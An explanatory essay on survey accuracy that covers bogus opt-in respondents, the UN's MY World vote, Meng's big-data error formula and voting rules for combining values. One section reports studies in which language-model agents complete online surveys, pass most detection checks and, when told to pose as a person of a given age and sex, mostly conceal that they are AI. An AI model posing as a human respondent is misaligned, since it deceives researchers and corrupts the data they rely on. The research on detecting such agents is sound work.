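*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) compares the accuracy of probability and opt-in samples after weighting. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 Americans in three probability samples and three opt-in samples. It weighted all six in the same way, using age, sex, education, ethnicity, region, religion, party, volunteering, voter registration, internet use and other characteristics. After weighting, the average error against government data on 28 variables was 2.6 points for the probability samples and 5.8 for the opt-in ones.

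The errors for some groups were much larger. On the 25 variables with reliable figures for groups, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30, 10.8 for Hispanic adults and 7.2 for Black adults, but only 5.8 for white adults and 2.6 for people over 64. In the probability samples, the errors for young, Hispanic and Black adults were between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The opt-in errors for young and Hispanic adults were almost twice those for all adults, and a buyer who looked only at the overall figures would have had little warning of this.

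The opt-in companies had filled quotas for age and ethnicity, so a shortage of young or Hispanic respondents was mostly not the cause. Many of the people who said they were young or Hispanic probably were not. Pew calls them bogus respondents, meaning people who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward for finishing. They tend to say yes to everything. Government data show that about 0.1% of adults received at least three of four kinds of benefit, such as food stamps and unemployment pay, in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 6–9% said they had, as did 16–19% of those who called themselves Hispanic.

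Mercer and Lau suggest that bogus respondents may claim to belong to these groups because they are guessing which answers will qualify them for a survey, or because they answer yes to a question about Hispanic origin as they do to other questions. Another reason they suggest is that the menu of birth years started with the most recent, so pretending to be old took more scrolling.

This undermines weighting at its first step, because a weight can only help if the respondent belongs in the cell. If 5 of the 20 group members in the earlier example are impostors, they are 0.5% of the sample, but after weighting they make up 2.5% of the national figure and a quarter of the group's own figure. Each impostor gets more weight the more under-represented the group is.

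Careless or dishonest answers can damage a group's reputation. In a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the statement to a probability sample, only 3% of young Americans agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Nearly everyone in the 20% may have answered carelessly or lied about their age.

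All three probability samples overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though Pew had weighted them by voter registration and volunteering. The opt-in samples came within 3 points. People who join survey panels are more civically active than other people, and weighting removed only part of the difference. All six samples did well on how people had voted in 2020, so Pew's results don't contradict the Xbox study, since an election forecast is one of the easier things to get right with a bad sample.

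### Removing false respondents

If bogus respondents are the problem, pollsters could try to remove them before weighting. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways to do this on 11,114 people who took an opt-in survey just after the 2024 American election.

The first was a set of trap questions about things that almost nobody has done. Ten per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. The second was a commercial screening service that gives people a short test before the survey. The third was a check of respondents' names and addresses against a national file of registered voters, which excluded anyone who did not match. Mercer measured the results by counting people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, and by checking how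 much the order of the options changed the answers. The order should have little effect if people read the options.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial screening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes 10 or more times, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, aged 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
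| Average effect of answer order, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Matching respondents to voter records made the data worse, especially for young and Hispanic adults, even though it looks like the strictest check. About half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and most of them were genuine. Only 3% of those who declined said yes 10 or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed to be identified. Some bogus respondents gave details, possibly someone else's, that matched a real voter. Matching also discards honest respondents who aren't registered to vote. A check meant to keep false members of a group out of a survey can therefore remove real ones, especially if they have reason to be careful about giving strangers their address.

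Trap questions and commercial screening improved the data, but neither removed the problem. The commercial service would have rejected nearly half the respondents, 70% of those rejected at least partly because of a poor written answer. It flagged people with no more than a high school education 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some of the less educated people it flagged were surely bogus, but a test that relies on writing may also reject honest people who write little, and Mercer had no way to count how many honest people were rejected.

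All three methods also made one result less accurate. Before screening, the weighted sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, close to Trump's actual lead of about 2 points. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones, who often claim to have voted for the winner, had offset this lean. A total can be accurate because two errors happen to cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel within each group.

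### AI agents that answer surveys

The bogus respondents in these studies were probably mostly people. In Pew's 2024 survey, about 1% of written answers looked AI-written, though Mercer notes that subtler ones may have gone undetected. Pollsters have since begun to worry about AI agents, programs built on a language model that can complete a web survey without help. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that gave coherent answers and passed the usual checks.

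Researchers disagree about how many survey respondents are AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on a range of agents. They kept the five that worked best, which included checks of typing patterns and instructions that only a machine would see. Every commercial agent running with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, but only 2.4% of the people did. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

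An earlier study found far fewer. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, and outsiders can't check the detection tool. The study also included only participants with high approval ratings. Both studies still found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform and that some others had fairly few flagged responses. The earlier study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because they showed poor comprehension, while real AI agents outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

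Part of the disagreement is about what to count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents sent to a single survey, and agents that maintain an identity on a panel for months. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third is much harder. (Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.) Chatbot help may be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with a written question. That doesn't prove they used a chatbot, and some may have wanted a translation.

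False answers of either kind can shift a result about values. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Respondents on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating well above that of people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged answers.

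Cost has so far been a defence against agents that take surveys. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey and earned only $1. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will last. They ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three of the agents used free models on an ordinary computer with a powerful graphics card, costing only electricity, and did about as well as the commercial ones. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Their written answers were the clearest sign that they weren't human. The three free models were small and the runs date from early 2026, so newer models may well write more like people.

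Pollsters also can't count on AI agents to identify themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), commercial agents often said they were AI and refused surveys not meant for them. But when Rilla and colleagues told their nine agents to pose as a person of a given age and sex, only one regularly admitted to using AI. Such an agent can claim whichever age or ethnicity a survey is short of, and weighting will then multiply its answers.

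Probability panels are much better protected, because nobody can sign up for them. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, estimates that someone with five AI accounts could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but that cheating on Pew's panel would earn about $22. But probability panels are expensive, especially for studying small groups. Mercer and Lau note that part of the appeal of opt-in samples is that they provide many interviews with hard-to-reach people at low cost. An open link is even cheaper. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

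## Why can millions of answers mislead more than a thousand?

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but the error caused by volunteers differing from other people can stay just as large. A result from millions of volunteers can therefore look precise and still be several percentage points wrong.

### The MY World vote

In December 2012, UNDP, the UN Millennium Campaign and two partner organisations launched MY World, a global vote on development priorities. The organisers wanted the public to help choose replacements for the Millennium Development Goals, which dated from 2000 and were due to expire in 2015. Voters picked the six of 16 issues that would make the most difference to them and their families, and could add one of their own. According to TechChange's *My World 2015 and mobiles* (2014), the organisers sorted earlier research, household surveys and the existing goals into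 15 themes. They compared these with 17,000 text messages in which young Ugandans named the problem they most wanted their government to solve, and 96% of the messages fitted a theme. They settled on 16 issues after consulting experts.

People could vote on a website, by text message, by automated phone call in a few countries, or on paper ballots that volunteers took to schools, markets and villages. The count had passed 7 million by December 2014, according to UN News' *'7 million voices' weigh in on future development agenda in UN survey* (2014). The UN SDG Action Campaign, the Millennium Campaign's successor, reported over 9.7 million votes from 194 countries when voting ended in September 2015. "A good education" came first, ahead of better healthcare, better job opportunities, and an honest and responsive government. Political freedoms and freedom from discrimination were in the bottom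 five, and action on climate change came last.

The organisers regularly gave the latest results to the UN Secretary-General and to the Open Working Group, where governments drafted the new goals, according to Scoop's *'My World' Survey*. The UN's Deputy Secretary-General called the findings "crucial inputs". Governments adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals in September 2015, but it is hard to establish how much the vote influenced them. *The Representativeness of Global Deliberation* (Sénit, Biermann and Kalfagianni, 2017) found nothing on the MY World website about whether or how the results would feed into the negotiations. Climate action became one of the 17 goals despite coming last in the vote. The Overseas Development Institute, which helped run MY World, had argued in *Listening to 1 Million Voices* (2013) that climate change deserved attention anyway, because it would affect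 food and water, which voters ranked much higher.

### Who voted

The voters were very young and unusually well educated. By December 2014, 77% were 30 or under, and only 2% were over 60, compared with 12% of the world's population. Gellers (2016) found in *Crowdsourcing global governance* that 43% had gone beyond secondary school, compared with 12% of people worldwide. About 81% voted on paper, 7% on the website and under 7% by text message.

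ODI reported that almost three times as many men as women voted by text in the first 1.13 million votes. The United Nations' *We the Peoples* (2014) still shows an imbalance among all votes by mobile phone, with 71% from men and 25% from women. Women in poor countries are less likely to own a phone, which probably explains part of the gap. Few people of either sex replied when a polling firm texted 13 million people in 15 countries, and only about 1% completed the survey. Many others gave their age and sex but stopped before picking six issues.

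Sénit and colleagues calculated that five countries (Mexico, Nigeria, India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) supplied 75% of the votes but had 25% of the world's population. The main reason was how hard local partners worked. In Mexico City, 3,000 young volunteers gathered 1.6 million votes in three months. Nigeria used its national youth service and collected over 2.7 million, more than a quarter of the final total.

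Before a drive for votes in May 2014, Corinne Woods, director of the UN Millennium Campaign, said in a United Nations press release that MY World needed at least 10 million voters to be "truly representative of the world at large". The final total came close to that, but as it grew, the voters became less like the world's population in at least one way, their age. About 53% of the world's people were under 30, while the share among MY World voters was 64% in May 2013, according to IISD, 68% that September, and 78% by September 2015, when the count had reached 8.5 million.

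The ranking also changed as votes came in. Protecting forests, rivers and oceans fell from 8th place after 1.13 million votes to 14th after 7 million. Some people may have changed their minds in those 15 months, but the mix of voters also changed, with paper ballots rising from half of the total to about four-fifths. The United Nations acknowledged that the issue ranked low partly because only 4% of votes came from the most developed countries, where it is more popular. Those countries have about 17% of the world's people.

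The top of the ranking varied less. Gellers found that education came first among paper, web and text voters, followed by healthcare, jobs and honest government in varying orders. This is some evidence that education ranks high, but all three groups could share a bias. Volunteers collected many of the ballots in schools and universities, where people may well be more likely than others to choose education.

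ODI also reported on seven countries where partners had put the MY World question to nationally representative samples. Education came first in Indonesia, the Philippines and Liberia, healthcare in Nigeria and Ghana, and clean water in Kenya and Senegal. Education never ranked below fourth, so the global result was roughly right for these countries, but it had the wrong top priority for four of them.

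### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how far the average answer in any survey is from the true population average. Suppose n people answer out of a population of N. For each person in the population, let R be 1 if they answered and 0 if they didn't, and let G be 1 if they would choose education and 0 if they wouldn't. The average of R over the whole population is n/N, the share who answered, which Meng calls f. The average of G over the whole population is the true share who would choose education.

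The survey can count a person only if they answered, so its result is the total of R × G divided by n. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true share gives the error:

error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) ÷ f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of whether people who answer tend to be people who would choose education. A covariance always equals the correlation between two quantities, ρ, multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of each. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no tendency either way. Since R can only be 0 or 1, its spread is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n). With σ for the spread of G, the result is:

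error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Suppose 50 of the 100 people in a town want a new road. Twenty people answer a survey and 12 of them want the road, so the survey result is 60%, which is 10 points too high. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The spreads of R and G are 0.4 and 0.5, so the correlation is 0.02 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 × √(80/20) × 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the 10-point error.

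The formula is algebra, so it holds for any survey, as long as people answer truthfully. Random selection works well because it keeps the correlation tiny. The correlation is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.000014 for 5 billion people. A larger population increases the term under the square root but shrinks the correlation to match, so 1,000 random answers describe a large country about as well as a small one.

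When people choose whether to answer, nothing makes the correlation between answering and holding a particular opinion shrink as the population, N, grows. Meng shows that if this correlation stays the same, the error grows with √N relative to the error of a random sample of the same size. For a given correlation, accuracy depends on the share of the population that answers, and that share has to be enormous. With a correlation of 0.05, answers from half of all American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. A sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased, as *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out, but hardly any collection of opinions comes near that share.

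### What 7 million ballots are worth

If 7 million of about 5 billion adults voted, the term √((N − n)/n) would be about 26.7. (MY World also let children vote, so this is only an illustration.) If half of all adults would choose some issue, σ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.005 between voting and choosing that issue, the error would be 0.005 × 26.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

To find the number of random answers that would be as accurate, Meng sets the typical error of a random sample equal to this one. When the population is very large, that gives:

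effective sample size ≈ 1 ÷ (ρ² × (N − n)/n)

The effective sample size here is 1 ÷ (0.000025 × 713), or about 56. This figure accounts for bias, unlike the effective sample size that pollsters calculate from survey weights. Another 3 million ballots would have met the organisers' target of 10 million but, with the same correlation, would have raised the effective sample size only to about 80. That is as much information as 24 more random interviews would have added.

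When so few people vote, even a correlation as small as 0.005 reflects quite a large difference in behaviour. In this example, about 16 in every 10,000 adults who would choose the issue cast a ballot, compared with about 12 in every 10,000 of the others. A difference of that size is plausible in a vote that depended on where volunteers set up their tables.

Nobody knows the true correlation for MY World. It can't be calculated from the ballots alone, because that would also require the opinions of people who didn't vote. Each of the 16 issues also has its own correlation, and some may be close to zero. The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's study of the 2016 American presidential election, where he could compare a large survey with the actual result. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible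 voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as informative as 400 random ones. Opinions on development could easily have a larger or smaller correlation than votes for Trump, so the figure of 56 only illustrates how little information 7 million ballots might provide.

The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this error. For 7 million random answers it would be 0.04 points, but the error in the illustration is 6.7 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". It can affect any large collection of volunteers' views, including the 81,000 interviews that the AI company Anthropic conducted using its model Claude.

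### Three surveys and an official count

Most questions about values have no true figure to compare a survey with, but vaccination does, because governments count doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the official count of people who had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine between January and May 2021.

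| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per round | 1,000 per round |
| Source of respondents | Active Facebook users | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | A panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Weights for education and ethnicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

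Both large surveys greatly overestimated how many people were vaccinated. The smallest survey had a wide margin of error, and the official figure fell inside it in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a chart and fell far from the official figure. In April 2021, its effective sample size was less than 10. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to reduce a quarter of a million answers to that effective size.

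The official count was also imperfect, because states reported some doses late. But by that count about 60% of adults had received a first dose by mid-May, so even if the true figure was a tenth higher, that would explain only about 6 points of the 17-point gap.

The differences in accuracy came mostly from how the surveys found people. Axios-Ipsos gave a tablet and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address. Adults with no more than a high school education were 14% of its respondents but 39% of the population. Weighting corrected that share, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points, presumably because the less educated people who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. The Facebook survey did not weight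 for education or ethnicity, and Black and Asian adults made up only about half their true share of its weighted sample.

These gaps also affect estimates of attitudes. Household Pulse found that 39% of Black adults and 43% of Asian adults were unvaccinated but willing to have the vaccine, compared with 33% of white adults, so a survey with too few Black and Asian respondents will make the public seem less willing than it is. The Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 points lower than Household Pulse's, although the two asked almost the same question. An official who read only the Facebook figures might have put too much effort into persuading people and too little into getting the vaccine to those who already wanted it.

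The team behind the Facebook survey advised caution about its totals and meant it mainly for comparing places, groups and dates. Those comparisons would be reasonable if the survey's error were constant, because it would cancel out. But Bradley and colleagues found that the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the rise in vaccination. In March, its ranking of states barely agreed with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.78 by May, so the state comparisons did become useful, but researchers needed an official count to tell when.

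Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the global version of the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average in mid-2021, while a designed survey with about a tenth as many respondents was off by 14. That is still a large error, and other small surveys can be biased too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points, usually an overestimate. A thousand answers are better than millions only if the pollster has worked hard to reach the people who don't volunteer.

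### In defence of MY World

MY World reached many people whom online polls miss. The least developed countries have 16% of the world's population but supplied 40% of the voters. About 2.3 million of the first 7 million voters had no more than a primary education. That is about a third, compared with about 62% of the world's population, so people with little schooling were still under-represented. An online poll would have under-represented them much more, since over two-thirds of those who voted on MY World's website had gone beyond secondary school.

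MY World looks even better when compared with the UN's other ways of consulting the public. Sénit and colleagues also studied an online vote held before the UN's 2012 conference on sustainable development, and the hearings at which outside groups addressed the Open Working Group. People from the most developed countries made up only 5% of MY World's voters, but 68% of voters in the pre-conference vote and 64% of speakers at the hearings. A quarter of all speakers at the hearings lived in New York.

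The paper ballots also reached people whom hardly any survey would find. In Delhi, students and a local charity took them to 112 waste pickers at the city's landfills. Of these, 105 chose better job opportunities, 77 chose education, and only 51 chose healthcare, which came second worldwide. In a total of 7 million, 112 ballots have no visible effect, but the UN published this group's results separately. The group was not a random sample of Delhi's waste pickers, but its results are probably better evidence of their views than any national average.

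The organisers had aims besides measurement. They wanted people to feel that the new goals belonged to them, and to show that the UN could consult the public cheaply. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference on 'MY World' Initiative for Post-2015 Development Agenda* (2013), Olav Kjørven of UNDP also hoped that evidence of what people wanted would raise "the cost and the pain of walking away" for leaders negotiating the goals. A campaign can achieve these aims without a representative sample. TechChange described the voters as "a proactive (if not representative) group of citizens" and noted that an early count was statistically valid in only eight of more than 180 countries.

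This is a good defence of holding the vote, but not of everything the organisers said about the results. In its report on the first 7 million votes, the United Nations said that the demand for education, health and jobs "holds true whoever you are or wherever you live". But in the UN's own figures from spring 2014, healthcare ranked sixth and jobs eleventh among voters in the richest countries. Using the vote to claim worldwide agreement also made it easier to overlook people with other priorities.

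The organisers later separated the two purposes in MY World 2030, which tracks progress on the goals. They planned one survey open to anyone and another, which they called "scientific", for nationally representative samples in selected countries.

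## How are many people's values combined into one result, and what happens to minorities?

Even if everyone in a population answered a survey honestly, someone would still have to combine the answers. Different aggregation rules can produce different results from the same answers, and the combined result can omit the views of a group that the survey counted properly.

Suppose 100 people rank three values. Forty-five rank jobs first, then health, then freedom from discrimination ("freedom" for short). Another 35 rank health first, then jobs, then freedom. The remaining 20 rank freedom first, then health, then jobs.

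The simplest rule, plurality, counts only first choices, so jobs win with 45. The Borda count, named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each value points for its place in each person's ranking. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, health wins with 45 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 135 points. Pairwise majority, which Borda's contemporary Nicolas de Condorcet favoured, compares values two at a time. Health beats jobs by 55 to 45 and freedom by 80 to 20.

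| Rule | Jobs | Health | Freedom | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 45 | 35 | 20 | Jobs |
| Borda count (points) | 125 | 135 | 40 | Health |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Health |

Freedom comes last under all three rules, although 20 of the 100 people put it first. Those people have some influence, because their second choices put health ahead of jobs. But a report that health is the public's top priority would not show that anyone had mentioned discrimination.

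A proportional rule treats minorities better. Suppose 100 people are choosing a list of five commitments, with plenty of options for each value. Jobs are the favourite value of 45 people, health of 35 and freedom of 20. If everyone votes for five commitments that serve their favourite value, and the five with the most votes win, all five will be about jobs. A proportional rule instead gives one place to every 20 people. Jobs get two places with 5 people left over, health gets one with 15 left over, and freedom gets exactly one. The last place goes to health, which has the largest remainder, so the list has two commitments on jobs, two on health and one on freedom. This only works when the result can have several parts. A group that makes up 3% of the population would need a list of about 30 places to be sure of one, and a government may still fund only the first few.

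The Borda count and pairwise majority can also disagree. If 51 people rank jobs first, then health, then freedom, and 49 rank health first, then freedom, then jobs, a majority prefers jobs to everything else, but health wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this kind of dispute back to Borda and Condorcet themselves. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats AI training as a form of voting, explains that the Borda count rewards widely acceptable options over those with a narrow majority, which helps the 49 in this example. Critics object that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition, and a marginalised group's demands may well be among the latter.

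### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The 45 people who want jobs could win the Borda count by lying. If they ranked health last, health would fall to 90 points and jobs would win with 125. Freedom would rise to 85, so the published figures would also show a concern about discrimination that these people don't have. Jobs would overtake health even though nobody had changed which of the two they ranked higher.

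Adding a near-duplicate option can have the same effect without anyone lying. Suppose the organisers add "better-paid jobs" to the list, and everyone ranks it just below jobs. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, jobs now beat health by 225 points to 190. Under plurality, the extra option could instead hurt jobs by splitting the 45 votes for jobs.

Pairwise majority avoids both problems, but its results can form a cycle in which no value comes first. If a third of people rank jobs above health above freedom, another third rank health above freedom above jobs, and the rest rank freedom above jobs above health, then two-thirds prefer jobs to health, two-thirds prefer health to freedom, and two-thirds prefer freedom to jobs.

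The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options has some such flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that no rule can meet together:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
- The result is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
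- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

Pairwise majority fails the condition about circles, and the Borda count fails the one about pairs. There are ways around the theorem. For example, circles can't arise if the number of people is odd, the options lie along a line, such as from low to high spending, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Pairwise majority then picks the middle person's favourite.

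Majority rule has a strong case when there are only two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Giving extra weight to the votes of a small group means no longer treating all voters alike.

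None of Arrow's conditions protects a minority either. They forbid letting one person always decide the result, but they allow 51% of people to always decide it. Someone who found a way around the theorem would still have to decide how much weight to give the 20 people in the example.

Lying is just as hard to eliminate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner, could pick any of three or more options and has no dictator, then someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Adding chance can remove the incentive. In a random dictatorship, the organisers adopt the choice of one person drawn at random, so nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a lie-proof rule for AI training. Freedom would win one draw in five, which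 is fair to the 20 people over many draws, but a government setting its goals for the next decade draws only once.

### Ratings and the strength of preferences

Arrow assumed that people only rank options. A ranking doesn't show whether people who put freedom last think it unimportant or only slightly less important than health. Surveys that ask people to rate each value can show the difference.

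One way to combine grades is to take the median, the middle grade when they are put in order. With an odd number of people, this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the median doesn't help the minority much. If 80 of 100 people grade freedom as "minor", the median is "minor" whatever grades the other 20 give.

An average does change with how strongly the 20 feel. Suppose the 80 give freedom 2 out of 10. If the 20 give it 5, the average is 2.6, and if they give it 10, the average is 3.6. But this makes sense only if a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape Arrow's result, because the rule also has to compare one person's feelings with another's. Grades have a similar weakness, because a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies if people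 have very different standards for "important".

The designers of a scale often simply assume a way to compare different people's answers. NICE's health scale, for example, assumes that a year in perfect health is worth the same to each person. This is a reasonable principle of equality, but interviews could not have established it.

### Giving more weight to the worst served

Some rules are meant to stop a majority from deciding everything. Abia Alonso and colleagues describe a family of them, which choose the result that minimises people's combined distance from it:

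(Σ dᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the result and what person i wants, and p sets how much weight large distances get. Suppose 80 residents want to spend 10% of a city's budget on accessibility, and 20 want to spend 50%. With p = 1, the result is the median, 10%, and the minority has no effect. With p = 2, it is the average, 18%, and with p = 3, it is about 23%. As p approaches infinity, only the greatest distance matters, and the result approaches 30%, halfway between the two groups.

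Abia Alonso and colleagues call this last rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how the worst-off fare under them. They recommend it for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter a great deal to a few people. Its drawback is that it ignores how many people hold each view. A single resident who wanted 50% would have as much effect as all 20, and one who demanded 90% would raise the result to 50%. The rule also favours whoever's views are furthest from everyone else's, even if that person isn't badly off, as a millionaire might be in a survey about tax.

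Abia Alonso and colleagues list no risk of bias for values of p in between. This seems too optimistic, because the choice of p can put the result anywhere from 10% to 30%, and they concede that the right p is hard to find.

### Group-informed consensus

In Polis, an online consultation tool, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software then groups participants by how they voted, without needing to know who they are. It calculates a score for each statement, called group-informed consensus, by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees.

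Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 830 supporters, or 83% of everyone. But its score is the product of the two agreement rates, which is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 70% support in both groups has fewer supporters but ranks higher, because its score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

This gives each group something close to a veto. It isn't absolute, because Polis adds one imaginary vote for and one against in each group, which keeps any score from reaching zero. A veto can protect a marginalised group from a hostile majority, but it can also let a comfortable minority block a change that would help people much poorer than themselves.

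The score also depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had grouped 400 of the 900 with the 100. Support for the first statement would be 90% in one group of 500 and 76% in the other, giving it a score of 0.68. The first statement would then rank above the second, although nobody's vote had changed. If the software instead split the 100 into two groups with the same opinions, the first statement's score would drop to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036.

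Because the groups come from voting patterns, a marginalised group may not be one of them. Wheelchair users who vote like everyone else on most statements will be spread across the groups, and their shared view about ramps will count for little. Anthropic and its partners used Polis in Collective Constitutional AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process offers no formal guarantees about how it combines preferences.

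### When people mean different things by a value

All these rules assume that people mean the same thing by each value they rank. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both put security first, though one wants strict gun control and the other wants to carry a gun. If a rule combines only their rankings, the result will show full agreement.

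Combining people's interpretations as well doesn't necessarily help. If half the population gives gun control the highest possible score for security, 1, and the other half gives it −1, the average is 0. The profile would then show security as society's highest value and gun control as neutral for security, which nobody believes. Abia and colleagues suggest averaging interpretations only when they differ slightly. Otherwise, researchers could list "personal security" and "public security" as separate values, so that each side can rank the one it means. This matters most for a minority when its members use a common word in an uncommon way, because the majority's meaning will dominate the average.

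By 2025, only one published method combined people's whole value systems, and its designers had not studied its ethical properties. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose judging future methods by the decisions they lead to, which should differ as little as possible from the decisions each person's own values would lead to. For a city budget, this means comparing lists of funded projects rather than rankings of values.

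### Counting people or counting countries

An international profile can give equal weight to people or to countries. Suppose 70% of Indians and 30% of Comorians approve of something. Weighting people equally gives about 70%, because India's population is so much larger. Weighting countries equally gives 50%, but each Comorian then counts as much as well over a thousand Indians. Pollsters who report the median country are also weighting countries equally, whether or not they say so.

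Counting each person equally is the natural choice for a profile meant to describe humanity, but India and China then make up over a third of the total. A UN body may instead want to know whether a goal has support in almost every country, because each government will have a vote on it. The European Parliament uses a compromise between counting people and counting countries. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, so a Maltese citizen has about nine times the weight of a German one, but Germany still has more weight as a country.

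Counting countries equally protects the majorities in small countries but not the minorities within any country. The Kurds, who live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, number in the tens of millions but are a minority in all four. Under either method, their views are split among four national results, each dominated by other groups. A raw count of volunteers, such as MY World's, uses neither method.

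### Combining votes with values in city budgets

Cities that let residents vote on spending face a similar question about whom to count, since turnout is low. Serramia and colleagues developed a way to choose projects using both the votes and a profile of the whole society's values. According to Abia and colleagues, the study tested this method on real data and found a set of projects that was almost optimal by the voters' priorities and largely satisfied people who hadn't voted.

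This is encouraging, though Serramia is an author of both papers, and the result depends on how well a project's match with someone's values predicts whether they would want it. Someone also has to decide how far the profile may override the ballots cast. A resident whose favourite project loses because of a statistical estimate of what non-voters want could reasonably complain. The stakes are usually modest, though. New York's participatory budget was $30 million in 2023, out of a city budget of $106 billion.

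### The voting rule inside AI training

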